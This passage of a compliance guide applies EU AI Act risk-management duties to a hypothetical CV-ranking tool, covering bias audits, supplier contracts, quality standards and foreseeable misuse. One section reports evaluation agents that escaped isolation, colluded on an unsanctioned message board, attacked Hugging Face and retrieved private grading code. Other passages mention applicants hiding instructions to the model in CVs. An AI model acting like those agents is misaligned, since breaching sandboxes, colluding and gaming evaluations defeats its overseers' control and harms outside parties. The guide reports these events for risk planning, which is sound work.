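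The fourth step is to explain how the warning could go missing. An applicant uploads a scanned CV. The extraction software returns an empty text, as its developers specified for images. The model gives a low score, as its instructions require when there is no evidence of the required skills, and the screen displays it. Every part has worked as specified, but an applicant who may be fully qualified is at the bottom of the list. This leads to the requirement that the tool never score an application from which it has extracted no text.

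The example company could apply FMEA to the whole tool and use STPA only at the few points where the tool influences a recruiter's decision. Both methods depend on what the analysts can imagine going wrong, and neither shows how often a fault occurs.

### What audits of language models have found

Published audits help a company judge which hazards are likely in the model it licenses. Auditors usually change one detail of an application and leave everything else the same.

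In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level vacancies in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. For each candidate, the models answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the person should advance to a phone interview.

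The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

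Even a small gap can affect many applicants when a tool is used at scale. If a tool with a gap of 2.12 points handled 20,000 applications a year from the disadvantaged group, about 424 fewer would advance. An average can also hide how arbitrary single decisions are. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.01 points. Some of these differences may reflect brittleness more than prejudice. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models used to match applicants to vacancies can react about as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones.

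Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on gender in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

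The two audits are compatible because they measured different outputs and changed different details. Keita and colleagues varied names, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the expert's role. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

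The form of the question also affects a model's answers. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias linked to names. But when they asked a model to choose between two CVs, the order in which it saw them significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

The context also matters. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive wording in a job advertisement lowered female candidates' scores across tests of six models.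 The example company cannot control how 40 employers write their advertisements, so it needs to test the tool with a wide range of advertisements.

None of this shows whether the company's own tool discriminates. A good result in a published audit is weak evidence if the tool uses a different version of the model, different instructions or a different form of output. The audits also concentrate on race and gender. A meta-analysis cited by Keita and colleagues found that, in experiments with human employers, discrimination against disabled and older candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. The company therefore has to test for discrimination by disability and age, even if it finds no published audit that does so.

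### What a provider can learn about a model it did not build

Punzi and colleagues stress that the company that builds a high-risk system is responsible for its compliance, even if the model supplier holds much of the evidence. Article 53(1)(b), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives that company a right to some of this evidence. The supplier must provide enough information for the company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet its own duties under the Act, but may still protect trade secrets.

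Annex XII sets the minimum content. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* page, the first items include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy and the release date. Other items cover the format and maximum size of inputs and, where applicable, information on the training data. The list does not include the results of the supplier's own evaluations. Those results are part of the documentation that Article 53(1)(a) reserves for the authorities, so the example company should ask for them in its contract.

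| Question | What the supplier must provide | What the company must test |
|---|---|---|
| May the company use the model for hiring? | Acceptable use policy and intended tasks | Nothing |
| Can the model process long CVs? | Maximum input size | Whether it overlooks details in long CVs |
| Does the training data neglect some groups? | Information on the data, where applicable | Accuracy for each group of applicants |
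| Does a gap for illness lower the score? | Nothing specific | Pairs of CVs with and without the gap |
| Does the model obey text inside a CV? | Nothing specific | The tool's response to such text |

Even a forthcoming supplier could not fully answer the last two questions, because the answers depend on the company's instructions to the model and on what the tool does with the model's output. The company should record which version of the model it tested, since the results may not hold for other versions.

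Open-source models present the opposite problem. Article 53(2) exempts their suppliers from this documentation duty if the model carries no systemic risk and its parameters are public. A company that builds on such a model can examine it directly, but may have no one to ask about the training data. With a commercial supplier, it is worth checking whether it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to keeping their documentation up to date and giving relevant parts to companies that build on their models, according to the copy of *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

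### When to consult the people affected

Under Recital 65 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers should involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant" as they choose measures against risks. *AI Risk Management* defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision. For a hiring tool, the best time to consult is before the company settles its list of hazards and designs its tests, because adding a hazard later means repeating work. It makes sense to consult again once there is a prototype to try, and again when the company extends the tool to new occupations or countries.

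A company of 60 people could speak to a dozen recent applicants and to organisations that represent disabled people, migrants or older workers, rather than run a large survey. Under the draft standard, advocacy groups, legal representatives and independent experts can represent people a system may affect.

Consultation can reveal hazards that testing misses, because testers vary only the details they have thought of. The company might test pairs of CVs in which one mentions a two-year illness. People who have been ill might say that they would never mention it, and would instead write "freelance work" or leave the dates vague. The test would then miss most of the applicants it was meant to protect. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that some minority applicants edit their CVs in a similar way, removing memberships to avoid discrimination. Applicants may also object to things that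 no accuracy test measures, such as a label telling employers that a career gap is "probably health-related".

A dozen conversations cannot show how common a problem is. The draft standard treats an applicant's sense of unfairness as relevant to whether the tool has interfered with a right, but not decisive. The company can use what applicants say to improve its tests, by adding CVs with vague dates and short spells of freelance work and measuring whether the tool marks them down.

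## Finding the risks in the developer's own operations

Tests show how the tool behaved on the day it was tested, but applicants encounter whatever version is running when they apply, and that depends on how the company updates, secures and supports the tool.

### How a sound tool goes wrong

Suppose an engineer adds a sentence to the tool's instructions so that the model gives more weight to recent experience, and releases the change without repeating the tests. People returning from a long illness drop down the lists at all 40 employers. The tool handles about 3,850 applications a week, so if nobody notices for a week, the faulty version will have ranked that many. If the engineer had first released it to two employers of average size, it would have ranked about 190 in that time. A staged release doesn't replace testing, because those 190 applicants still bear the risk, and too few of them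 may be returning from a long illness for the fault to show.

The supplier can also change the tool by changing its model, so the company needs a way to notice. One way is to run a fixed set of reference CVs through the tool every night and look for scores that move by more than their normal variation between runs. A small set can miss rare errors. If the new model misreads one CV in fifty, a random set of 50 will contain no affected CV about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50), compared with about 0.2% for a set of 300. The set should also include every language and common layout that the tool accepts, because a new model may fail on just one of them.

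Weak security gives outsiders the same power over the rankings as the company's engineers. Someone with a stolen password could rewrite the model's instructions, or copy CVs that mention a disability or trade union membership. The company needs to know who can change the tool, who can read the applications, and whether former employees can still log in.

Gaps in staff knowledge are harder to spot than a stolen password. An engineer may see in the test results that the tool ranks part-time workers lower and assume this reflects a sensible preference for experience. An employment lawyer would ask whether it indirectly discriminates against women, who work part-time more often than men. The test detected the pattern, but the company gave the results to someone who lacked the legal knowledge to interpret them.

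A complaint can also go to the wrong person. Support staff who mostly handle forgotten passwords may decide that an applicant's complaint about a rejection is the employer's responsibility and close it. If the company measures their work by the number of cases they close, they have a reason to close it quickly.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a newer source of operational risk. A coding agent with an engineer's access rights can change the model's instructions as easily as the engineer can. If one setting is wrong, an agent that tests the tool with fictitious applications could send a hundred of them to a real vacancy and push the real applicants down the list.

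### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

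The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others on 19 July to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot".

This harm came from the developer's own testing, not from a customer's use of a product, so a search limited to the finished product and its users would have missed it. Both the models' behaviour and the conditions in which OpenAI ran them helped cause it. A developer that tests agents should therefore ask, for each evaluation, what the agents could reach if their isolation failed, who outside the company would suffer, and how quickly staff could stop the agents.

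Article 9 gives developers little reason to ask these questions. It covers high-risk systems, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the AI Act unless it takes place in real-world conditions. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for the most capable models, goes further. Its signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release.

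California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Whatever the court decides, the next developer will find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable, because METR's findings are public.

The example company runs nothing on this scale, but it can take similar precautions. It can let its coding agent propose changes but not release them, and give its testing agent an account with no access to live vacancies. An engineer should then try to reach a live vacancy from that account to check that the restriction works.

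### Article 17 and the quality management standard

Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a written quality management system with thirteen elements. Several concern building the product, such as procedures for design, testing and data management. Others concern running the company, including how it manages changes, communicates with authorities and customers, keeps records, secures its supplies and divides responsibility among managers and staff. The thirteen also include the Article 9 process, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

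Providers can now follow a standard for this, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. Providers that follow the standard can therefore be presumed to meet the parts of Article 17 that it covers.

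The presumption has limits. An annex in the October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) matches the standard's clauses to the Act. The match for risk management holds only if the risk management process complies with Article 9, and the standard for that process, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The annex also marks Article 17(2), which lets providers scale the quality system to their size, as "not covered", so the example company has to decide for itself how much it can simplify.

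EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, gives the final version's scope in its catalogue. Under this scope, unlike the draft's, the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems. The final scope also drops "improvement" from the list of what the standard covers. This brings it closer to Article 17, which requires compliance and does not mention improvement. Other clauses may also have changed, so a provider that wants the presumption has to work from the final text.

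The draft defines quality as meeting the requirements of the AI Act, whereas the definition in ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, includes meeting customers' expectations. The difference matters for a hiring tool because all 40 employers could be happy with a ranking that unlawfully disadvantages older applicants. A company with an ISO 9001 certificate can reuse many of its procedures, but it cannot treat customer satisfaction as evidence that the tool treats applicants lawfully.

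Several clauses address the lapses described above. The provider must validate modifications before release, even if they are not "substantial". Under the Act, a change is substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The provider would have to test the engineer's extra sentence whether or not it counts as substantial.

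Testing every small edit from scratch would be slow. Under the draft, the provider can describe a type of routine change in advance, along with the test methods, acceptance limits and release steps. The example company might do this for adding new job titles, then run the agreed tests each time without working out again what to test.

The provider must also review the consequences of unintended changes, which would include a supplier's unannounced new model. It must be able to identify each version of the system and trace it to the companies that received it. If an applicant complains in October about a rejection in June, the company can then find out which instructions and model produced the ranking.

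CEN-CENELEC require the provider to determine what its staff need to know and to keep evidence that they know it. The provider must have access to people who understand the legal requirements, including those on fundamental rights, but need not employ them. For example, a company with 60 employees could pay an employment lawyer to review the discrimination tests before each major release.

The draft defines a complaint as a statement that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm. It doesn't specify who must make the statement, so an email from a rejected applicant counts as much as one from an employer. Management's regular review should cover complaints and the reports on how staff handled them. The draft also suggests a way for employees to report concerns, anonymously if they wish and with protection from reprisals. This is optional but useful in a small company, where an engineer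 who objects to a release may be objecting to the founder's decision.

The draft says less about the remaining two hazards. It lists cybersecurity among the requirements and leaves the detail to a separate standard, prEN 18282. None of the draft's clauses mentions AI agents that the provider uses in its own work. The example company can cover them by applying its rules on access, approval and records to agents as well as employees.

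### Which risks belong in which record

Clause 6.1 of the draft covers risks to the quality system itself, meaning anything that could stop the company's procedures from working, such as a lack of expertise or a supplier that withholds information. Clause 8.1 requires a risk management system for each AI system, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A note adds that the planning under clause 6.1 "is different from, and is not to be confused with" the process under clause 8.1.

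A company that mistakes its clause 6.1 list for a risk analysis could report that all its staff have had training and all its procedures are up to date, without ever having asked whether the tool marks down people who have been ill. If it makes the opposite mistake and puts every overdue training course into the product's plan, reviewers have to search for the risks to applicants among administrative tasks.

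The company register, which records what the company itself stands to lose, is a third record. One event can require an entry in all three:

| Event | Product's plan | Quality system | Company register |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer changes the instructions to the model | Tests the new ranking must pass, with limits for each group of applicants | Rule that a second person approves every release | Employers cancel contracts after a bad release |
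| The supplier replaces its model | Harm to applicants whose CVs the tool misreads; nightly test with reference CVs | Criteria for choosing and re-evaluating suppliers | Higher prices, or the loss of the model |
| Someone steals an engineer's password | Harm to applicants if rankings change or CVs leak | Access rights; closing the accounts of people who leave | Fines and the cost of recovery |
| The only tester with experience of discrimination cases resigns | Harm to applicants if a biased version passes a badly run test | A trained deputy and written test procedures | Cost of finding a successor |
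| Support staff close an applicant's complaint unread | Number of similar complaints that triggers a new analysis | A named reader and a deadline | Bad publicity |

The resignation threatens the testing procedure, so it is a risk under clause 6.1. If it leads to a badly run test and then to a biased release, qualified applicants lose interviews, and the plan has to list that as an operational risk. The company can choose the right record for each risk by asking what it would damage. Risks to a procedure belong in the quality system, risks to people outside the company belong in the plan, and risks to the company's own money or reputation belong in the register.

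The records also differ in how many products they cover. The draft requires the documentation of the quality system to be common to all the AI systems it covers. If the company launches a second tool, such as one that assesses video interviews, it needs a second plan but can keep the same quality system. It would still have to check whether the existing procedures suit the new tool, since people who can judge a test on CVs may know little about speech recognition.

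### Who answers for a risk

Putting a risk in the right record achieves little unless someone is responsible for acting on it. The last element of Article 17 is a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The draft standard adds that one specific role must be accountable for overseeing the risk management system and approving the measures against risk, but the provider can decide how to divide the rest of the work.

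The EU's code for general-purpose models has a more detailed scheme, which the example company can borrow. It has no duty to do so, because the code binds only those that sign it, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The table applies them to the ranking tool's ordinary product risks:

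| Responsibility | What it involves | In the 60-person company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board member with no part in daily business |
| Ownership | Managing the risks that one's own work creates | The head of product, with the head of support for complaints |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners assess risks and checking that they do | A part-time risk lead who reports to the chief executive |
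| Assurance | Giving the board an independent view of whether the process is adequate | An outside reviewer for a few days a year |

The EU Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist. One of the legal principles it considers is proportionality, which supports simplifying the scheme for a small company. The code itself lets smaller signatories give oversight to a single board member where a large one would need a committee.

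In a company with 60 employees, some people will have to fill more than one role, but the separation most worth keeping is between the person who wants the release and the person who judges the tests. If the head of product sets the release date, runs the discrimination tests and decides whether the results are good enough, the person judging the results has a strong reason to release on time.

Here is how the scheme might handle a complaint from an applicant with a foreign degree:

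1. Support staff recognise that the complaint concerns the ranking and pass it to the risk lead within two working days.
2. The risk lead looks up which version ranked the application and tests that version on similar CVs.
3. If the test confirms the fault, the head of product decides whether to turn off scoring for the affected applications while engineers correct it.
4. The risk lead records the decision and the reasons for it. If the head of product decides to leave scoring on, the risk lead can take the matter to the chief executive or the board member.
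5. Later, the outside reviewer reads a sample of closed complaints, including some that support staff never passed on.

The last step matters because the other four depend on support staff recognising that the complaint may be a sign of a fault. If they don't, the risk lead sees no complaints and may conclude that there is no fault.

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people with these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing resources. For the risk lead, that would mean time from an engineer, direct access to the complaints and a budget for running the reference CVs. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. A small company can observe its own culture fairly directly, for example by checking whether anyone has postponed a release because of a test result in the past year. If nobody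 has, the tests may all have gone well, or people may have learned not to raise problems.

### Suppliers and outsourced work

The company does not employ everyone whose work affects applicants. It licenses its model, rents servers, and might pay a contractor to handle support or rate the CVs in its test set. Under the draft standard, a provider may outsource tasks and roles but remains responsible for making sure the outsourced work complies.

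One practical reason for this rule is that only the provider knows the product's intended purpose, chooses its parts and sees how they work together. The model supplier serves thousands of products and cannot know that a small change in how its model reads dates will keep a particular group of applicants from getting interviews. If suppliers' contracts could relieve the provider of responsibility, nobody would have to examine the whole product. A contract can still require the supplier to compensate the provider for a fault in the model, but the provider must correct the tool and answer to the authorities.

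Outsourcing can also cause the company's tests to miss a fault. Suppose the company pays a contractor to rate 1,000 CVs and uses the ratings as the correct answers in its tests. If the contractor's staff underrate foreign degrees, a tool that does the same will score well. To check for this, the company could have an expert in foreign qualifications rate 100 of the CVs again, most of them from people with foreign degrees, without seeing the contractor's ratings. If the expert's ratings were consistently higher, that would suggest a problem with the test set.

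Article 25(4) requires both the provider and the supplier to make a written agreement. This gives a company of 60 people an argument when a much larger supplier offers only its standard terms. Those who publish free and open-source tools or components are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. The article also allows the AI Office to draw up voluntary model terms for these agreements.

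For the ranking tool, the agreement with the model supplier might include:

- sixty days' notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a model version, with access to both the old and the new version during that time;
- the results of the supplier's own tests for bias and for resistance to instructions hidden in documents;
- prompt notice of security flaws and of faults that other customers have reported;
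- help in answering questions from authorities about the model.

The overlap between versions is probably the most valuable of these terms, because the company could run its reference CVs through both versions and find the affected applicants before the new version ranks anyone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a supplier that has signed the code must provide the necessary documentation within 14 days, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. This documentation helps the company choose a model, but it does not replace advance notice of a change.

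A large supplier may refuse some of these terms. The draft standard requires providers to set criteria for selecting suppliers, in proportion to the system's risk, and to monitor and re-evaluate the suppliers they choose. A supplier that replaces its model without notice should do badly on those criteria, even if its model gives the best rankings. If the company keeps that supplier, it has to compensate with its own measures, such as running the reference CVs more often and keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready to take over. It should also be able to switch off scoring and show employers an unranked list until it has tested the new model.

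## Finding the risks in customers' use

A developer sees little of what customers do with its product after a sale. To find the risks from customers' use, it first has to state what the product is for, and then work out how people are likely to use it differently.

### How the provider's words fix the intended purpose

A system's intended purpose comes from everything the provider writes and says about it, including what sales staff promise. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission also looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service has no effect if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use.

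The guidelines are a non-binding draft about whether a system is high-risk, and the ranking tool already is. But Article 9 uses the same definition of intended purpose, so similar reasoning would probably apply to which uses of the tool count as intended. Suppose the company tells recruiters in the instructions to read every application, but promises "your ten best candidates in five minutes" in the brochure. An authority that reads both documents could conclude that the company intends recruiters to read only those ten applications.

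A useful statement of intended purpose names the users, the people the system assesses, the decision it supports and the conditions of use. For the ranking tool, it might read:

> The tool helps trained recruiters decide what order to read applications in for one advertised vacancy. It is for applications from people aged 18 or over, written in English, French or German. Recruiters read each application before they reject it.

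The company then has to check its website, sales slides and product demonstrations against this statement.

A provider would gain little by writing the statement so narrowly that most real use counts as misuse, because it must also estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse. If most customers will ignore a condition, their misuse is obviously foreseeable.

### Listing foreseeable misuse

The statement also gives the company a way to search for misuse. It can take each part in turn and ask how a customer might depart from it:

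| Part of the statement | Type of misuse | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters read each application before rejecting it | Over-reliance | They reject everyone below tenth place |
| Adults who apply in three languages | Use on the wrong people | An employer ranks 16-year-old apprentices, or CVs in Polish |
| The order in which to read applications | Reuse for another decision | An employer uses the scores to set starting salaries or choose redundancies |
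| Help for recruiters acting in good faith | Deliberate abuse | A recruiter rewrites the criteria until older applicants drop out |

Staff who deal with customers can add to the list. Support requests show what people are trying to do, and watching three recruiters work for an afternoon may reveal shortcuts they would not mention in a survey. If several potential customers have asked whether the tool can rank existing employees, the company cannot reasonably call that use unforeseeable.

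The list cannot cover every conceivable abuse. When the company leaves out a far-fetched one, it should record why, and reconsider if monitoring data from customers later shows the abuse occurring.

### Recruiters who never look below the top ten

Suppose each vacancy attracts 150 applications and recruiters read only the ten ranked highest. They would then read about 13,300 of the tool's 200,000 applications a year and leave 93% unread. The ranking effectively decides the outcome for the applicants whose applications go unread, even though a recruiter formally makes the decision.

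This does harm even if the tool is unbiased. If it ranks two of the ten strongest applicants for each vacancy below tenth place, about 2,700 strong applications a year go unread. If it also underrates foreign degrees, a disproportionate share of those applications will be from people with such degrees.

The company can discourage the habit through the interface. It could show applicants in broad groups instead of numbered places, or require a reason before a recruiter rejects many applications at once. It could also add five randomly chosen applications from lower down to each reading list. Recruiters should know that the list includes lower-ranked applications, but not which ones, because they may skip those they can identify. Their verdicts on these applications would also help the company estimate how often the tool misses a good applicant.

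### An employer who uses the tool to choose redundancies

An employer with 800 employees has to cut 60 jobs. Its personnel department uploads the CVs that employees submitted when they were hired, ranks them against current job descriptions and selects the 60 lowest.

The company's earlier tests used up-to-date CVs, so they provide little evidence about this use. The CV of an employee who joined 15 years ago omits those 15 years of experience, so long-serving employees, who tend to be older, are likely to rank low. Even if the tool treated older applicants fairly in the tests, it may still disadvantage older employees here. The harm is also greater, because these people lose a job they already have.

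Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment, and point 4(b) covers decisions to promote or dismiss people. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, point 4(b) also covers decisions that a manager formally takes while relying significantly on a system's output. The employer may also face stricter national rules, since Article 2(11) allows member states to protect workers more strongly than the Act does (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

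The company could make this misuse harder by accepting only applications that arrive through an employer's recruitment software for an open vacancy. It could also check for large uploads in which most email addresses belong to the employer. A few are normal, because employees apply for internal vacancies, but if 800 arrive at once, the company should block the upload and call the employer.

### Applicants who write for the machine

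Applicants can ask a chatbot to write or polish their CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models consistently preferred CVs they had generated to those written by humans or other models, even when the content was of equal quality. The researchers measured a bias of 67% to 82% against human-written CVs across major commercial and open-source models. An applicant whose chatbot runs on the same model as the ranking tool could therefore rank above a better-qualified person who wrote without help.

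An applicant who only improves the wording of a CV has done nothing wrong, and the employer is using the tool as intended. The risk therefore belongs under intended use, although people outside the company and its customers contribute to it. An applicant who hides instructions to the model in the CV, however, is trying to manipulate the tool. In both cases the model's response is a design weakness, so the company should file the risk under design and list the applicants' behaviour as a second cause.

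To measure the effect, the company could have its own model and two others rewrite 300 CVs without adding or removing facts. If the rewritten versions rise from 60th to 45th place on average, the 15-place gain is unrelated to qualifications. One remedy is to extract the facts into a fixed format before scoring them. The company would have to repeat the test afterwards, since the extraction may also work better on machine-written text.

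Asking applicants not to use chatbots would be a poor measure. The company could not enforce it, honest applicants would lose out, and some people with dyslexia or a different first language need the help.

### Does Article 9 require measures against misuse?

The argument for redundancy depends on the mismatch between Article 9(2)(d), which requires measures against the risks of intended use, and Article 9(5)(a), which refers to all the risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2. The text reproduced by the European Commission can be read in at least three ways.

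On a narrow reading, the provider must estimate the risks of misuse but need not adopt measures against them. The legislators mentioned misuse in point (b) but not in point (d). Article 9(5) begins by referring to the measures in point (d), so it may only describe how to choose those measures, not extend them to other risks.

On a wide reading, the provider also needs measures against misuse, because Article 9(5)(a) makes no exception for it. Recital 65, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also refers to "identifying and implementing risk mitigation measures for foreseeable misuse". Its statement that these measures should not require extra training of the system would be pointless if the provider didn't need them.

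The narrow reading also has the awkward consequence that point (d) requires no action on risks the provider discovers after release, because it leaves out point (c) as well. A defender could reply that the process is continuous, so a risk discovered after release becomes a known risk under point (a) at the next review, but point (a) covers only risks of intended use.

On a middle reading, a provider that has found a hazard under intended use has to deal with it wherever it causes harm. The provider would have to address the penalty for employment gaps, because it affects applicants as well as employees, but not the problem of 15-year-old CVs, because that arises mainly when an employer ranks existing staff.

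The wide reading is safer to follow and fits the recital best. Its extra cost is limited because Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. A company that follows the narrow reading saves the cost of a few design changes, but if a court rejects that reading, the company's own file will show that it foresaw the harm and chose to do nothing.

### How people decide with biased recommendations

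Providers often rely on recruiters to catch their tools' mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people catch them when the advice is biased. They analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 people in the United States, for 16 occupations from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

Each task presented five fictitious applicants. Four had similar qualifications, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two from one group and one from the other. They did one task without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

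For the better-paid occupations, the researchers estimated these probabilities:

| Recommendations | Probability of choosing a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real language models. In the condition that favoured White applicants, the simulated AI recommended them about 74% of the time, and participants chose a White majority at almost exactly the same rate. Participants resisted only when the bias was severe, and then only slightly.

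Three things might have reduced the effect, but the evidence for each is limited. One was an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, which some participants took before they screened applicants. Their choices followed racial stereotypes about job status less closely, by about 13 percentage points, but no comparison between individual conditions was statistically significant. The result also does not show that people followed the AI less.

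Scepticism helped only in some cases. The choices of participants who called the recommendations unimportant moved by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on AI advice once they noticed it was biased.

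The study probably overstates how readily a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Participants were not professional recruiters, and they saw simple recommendations instead of scores. But the researchers excluded the 15% of tasks in which people chose the unqualified applicant, so the results cover the more attentive choices.

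### Plans that rely on human oversight

The experiment suggests that a plan should not rely on recruiters to correct a biased ranking. Bias in the ranking tool would be especially hard for them to correct, because it shows up as a pattern across many vacancies and each recruiter sees only a few.

About 4% of applicants have foreign degrees, so a vacancy with 150 applications has about six of them. If the ranking were random, there would be a 66% chance that none of the six reached the top ten, so a recruiter who sees no foreign degrees there has no reason for suspicion. Across all 1,333 vacancies, however, about 530 people with foreign degrees should reach the top ten if they are as well qualified as everyone else. If only 250 do, the company has strong grounds to investigate, even though no individual recruiter could have noticed the shortfall.

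Recruiters are better placed to catch errors in single applications, such as a CV whose dates the tool has misread. To measure how often they do, the company could ask recruiters at several employers to work through 40 fictitious vacancies, each with one excellent applicant whom the tool has wrongly ranked 35th. If they find that person in six vacancies, they have caught 15% of such errors under test conditions, and would probably catch fewer on a busy day. The company could also give a second group unranked lists to test whether the ranking itself makes recruiters miss people.

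*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can check or skip a list of AI recommendations. It compared gender fairness in the AI's list, in the choices of recruiters who checked the list and in the choices of those who skipped it. The example company could make a similar comparison with its customers' data. But unless it assigns vacancies to the groups at random, differences between the vacancies could explain the result. The Jobindex study has the same limitation.

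### How the Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. CMS's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what Articles 13 and 14 require of providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers must do.

| Subject | The company, as provider | The employer, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Describe capabilities, limits, and intended and excluded uses | Follow the instructions |
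| Oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Input data | Explain what data the tool needs | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, where it controls the data |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from customers | Monitor the tool and report risks and serious incidents |
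| Logs | Build in automatic records | Keep those under its control for at least six months |
| Information | Give employers what they need to explain the tool | Tell applicants that it is using the tool |

Recital 65 adds that the instructions should cover circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks. The company would therefore have to exclude using the tool for redundancies and explain why it is unsuitable for them.

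The instructions also have to be realistic. An average employer would need 250 hours a year to read all the applications at three minutes each. The company could ask for less reading and design the tool to make that safer, for example by including the random applications.

Under Article 26(5), an employer that has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. This duty helps only if the employer notices the problem, and many employers will not know they have the duty. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who advises deployers describes a common belief that these duties are "the vendor's job". The company can correct this belief during customer training and give employers a simple form for reporting problems.

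Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of the credit and certain insurance systems listed in points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III. A city council that uses the ranking tool must make the assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

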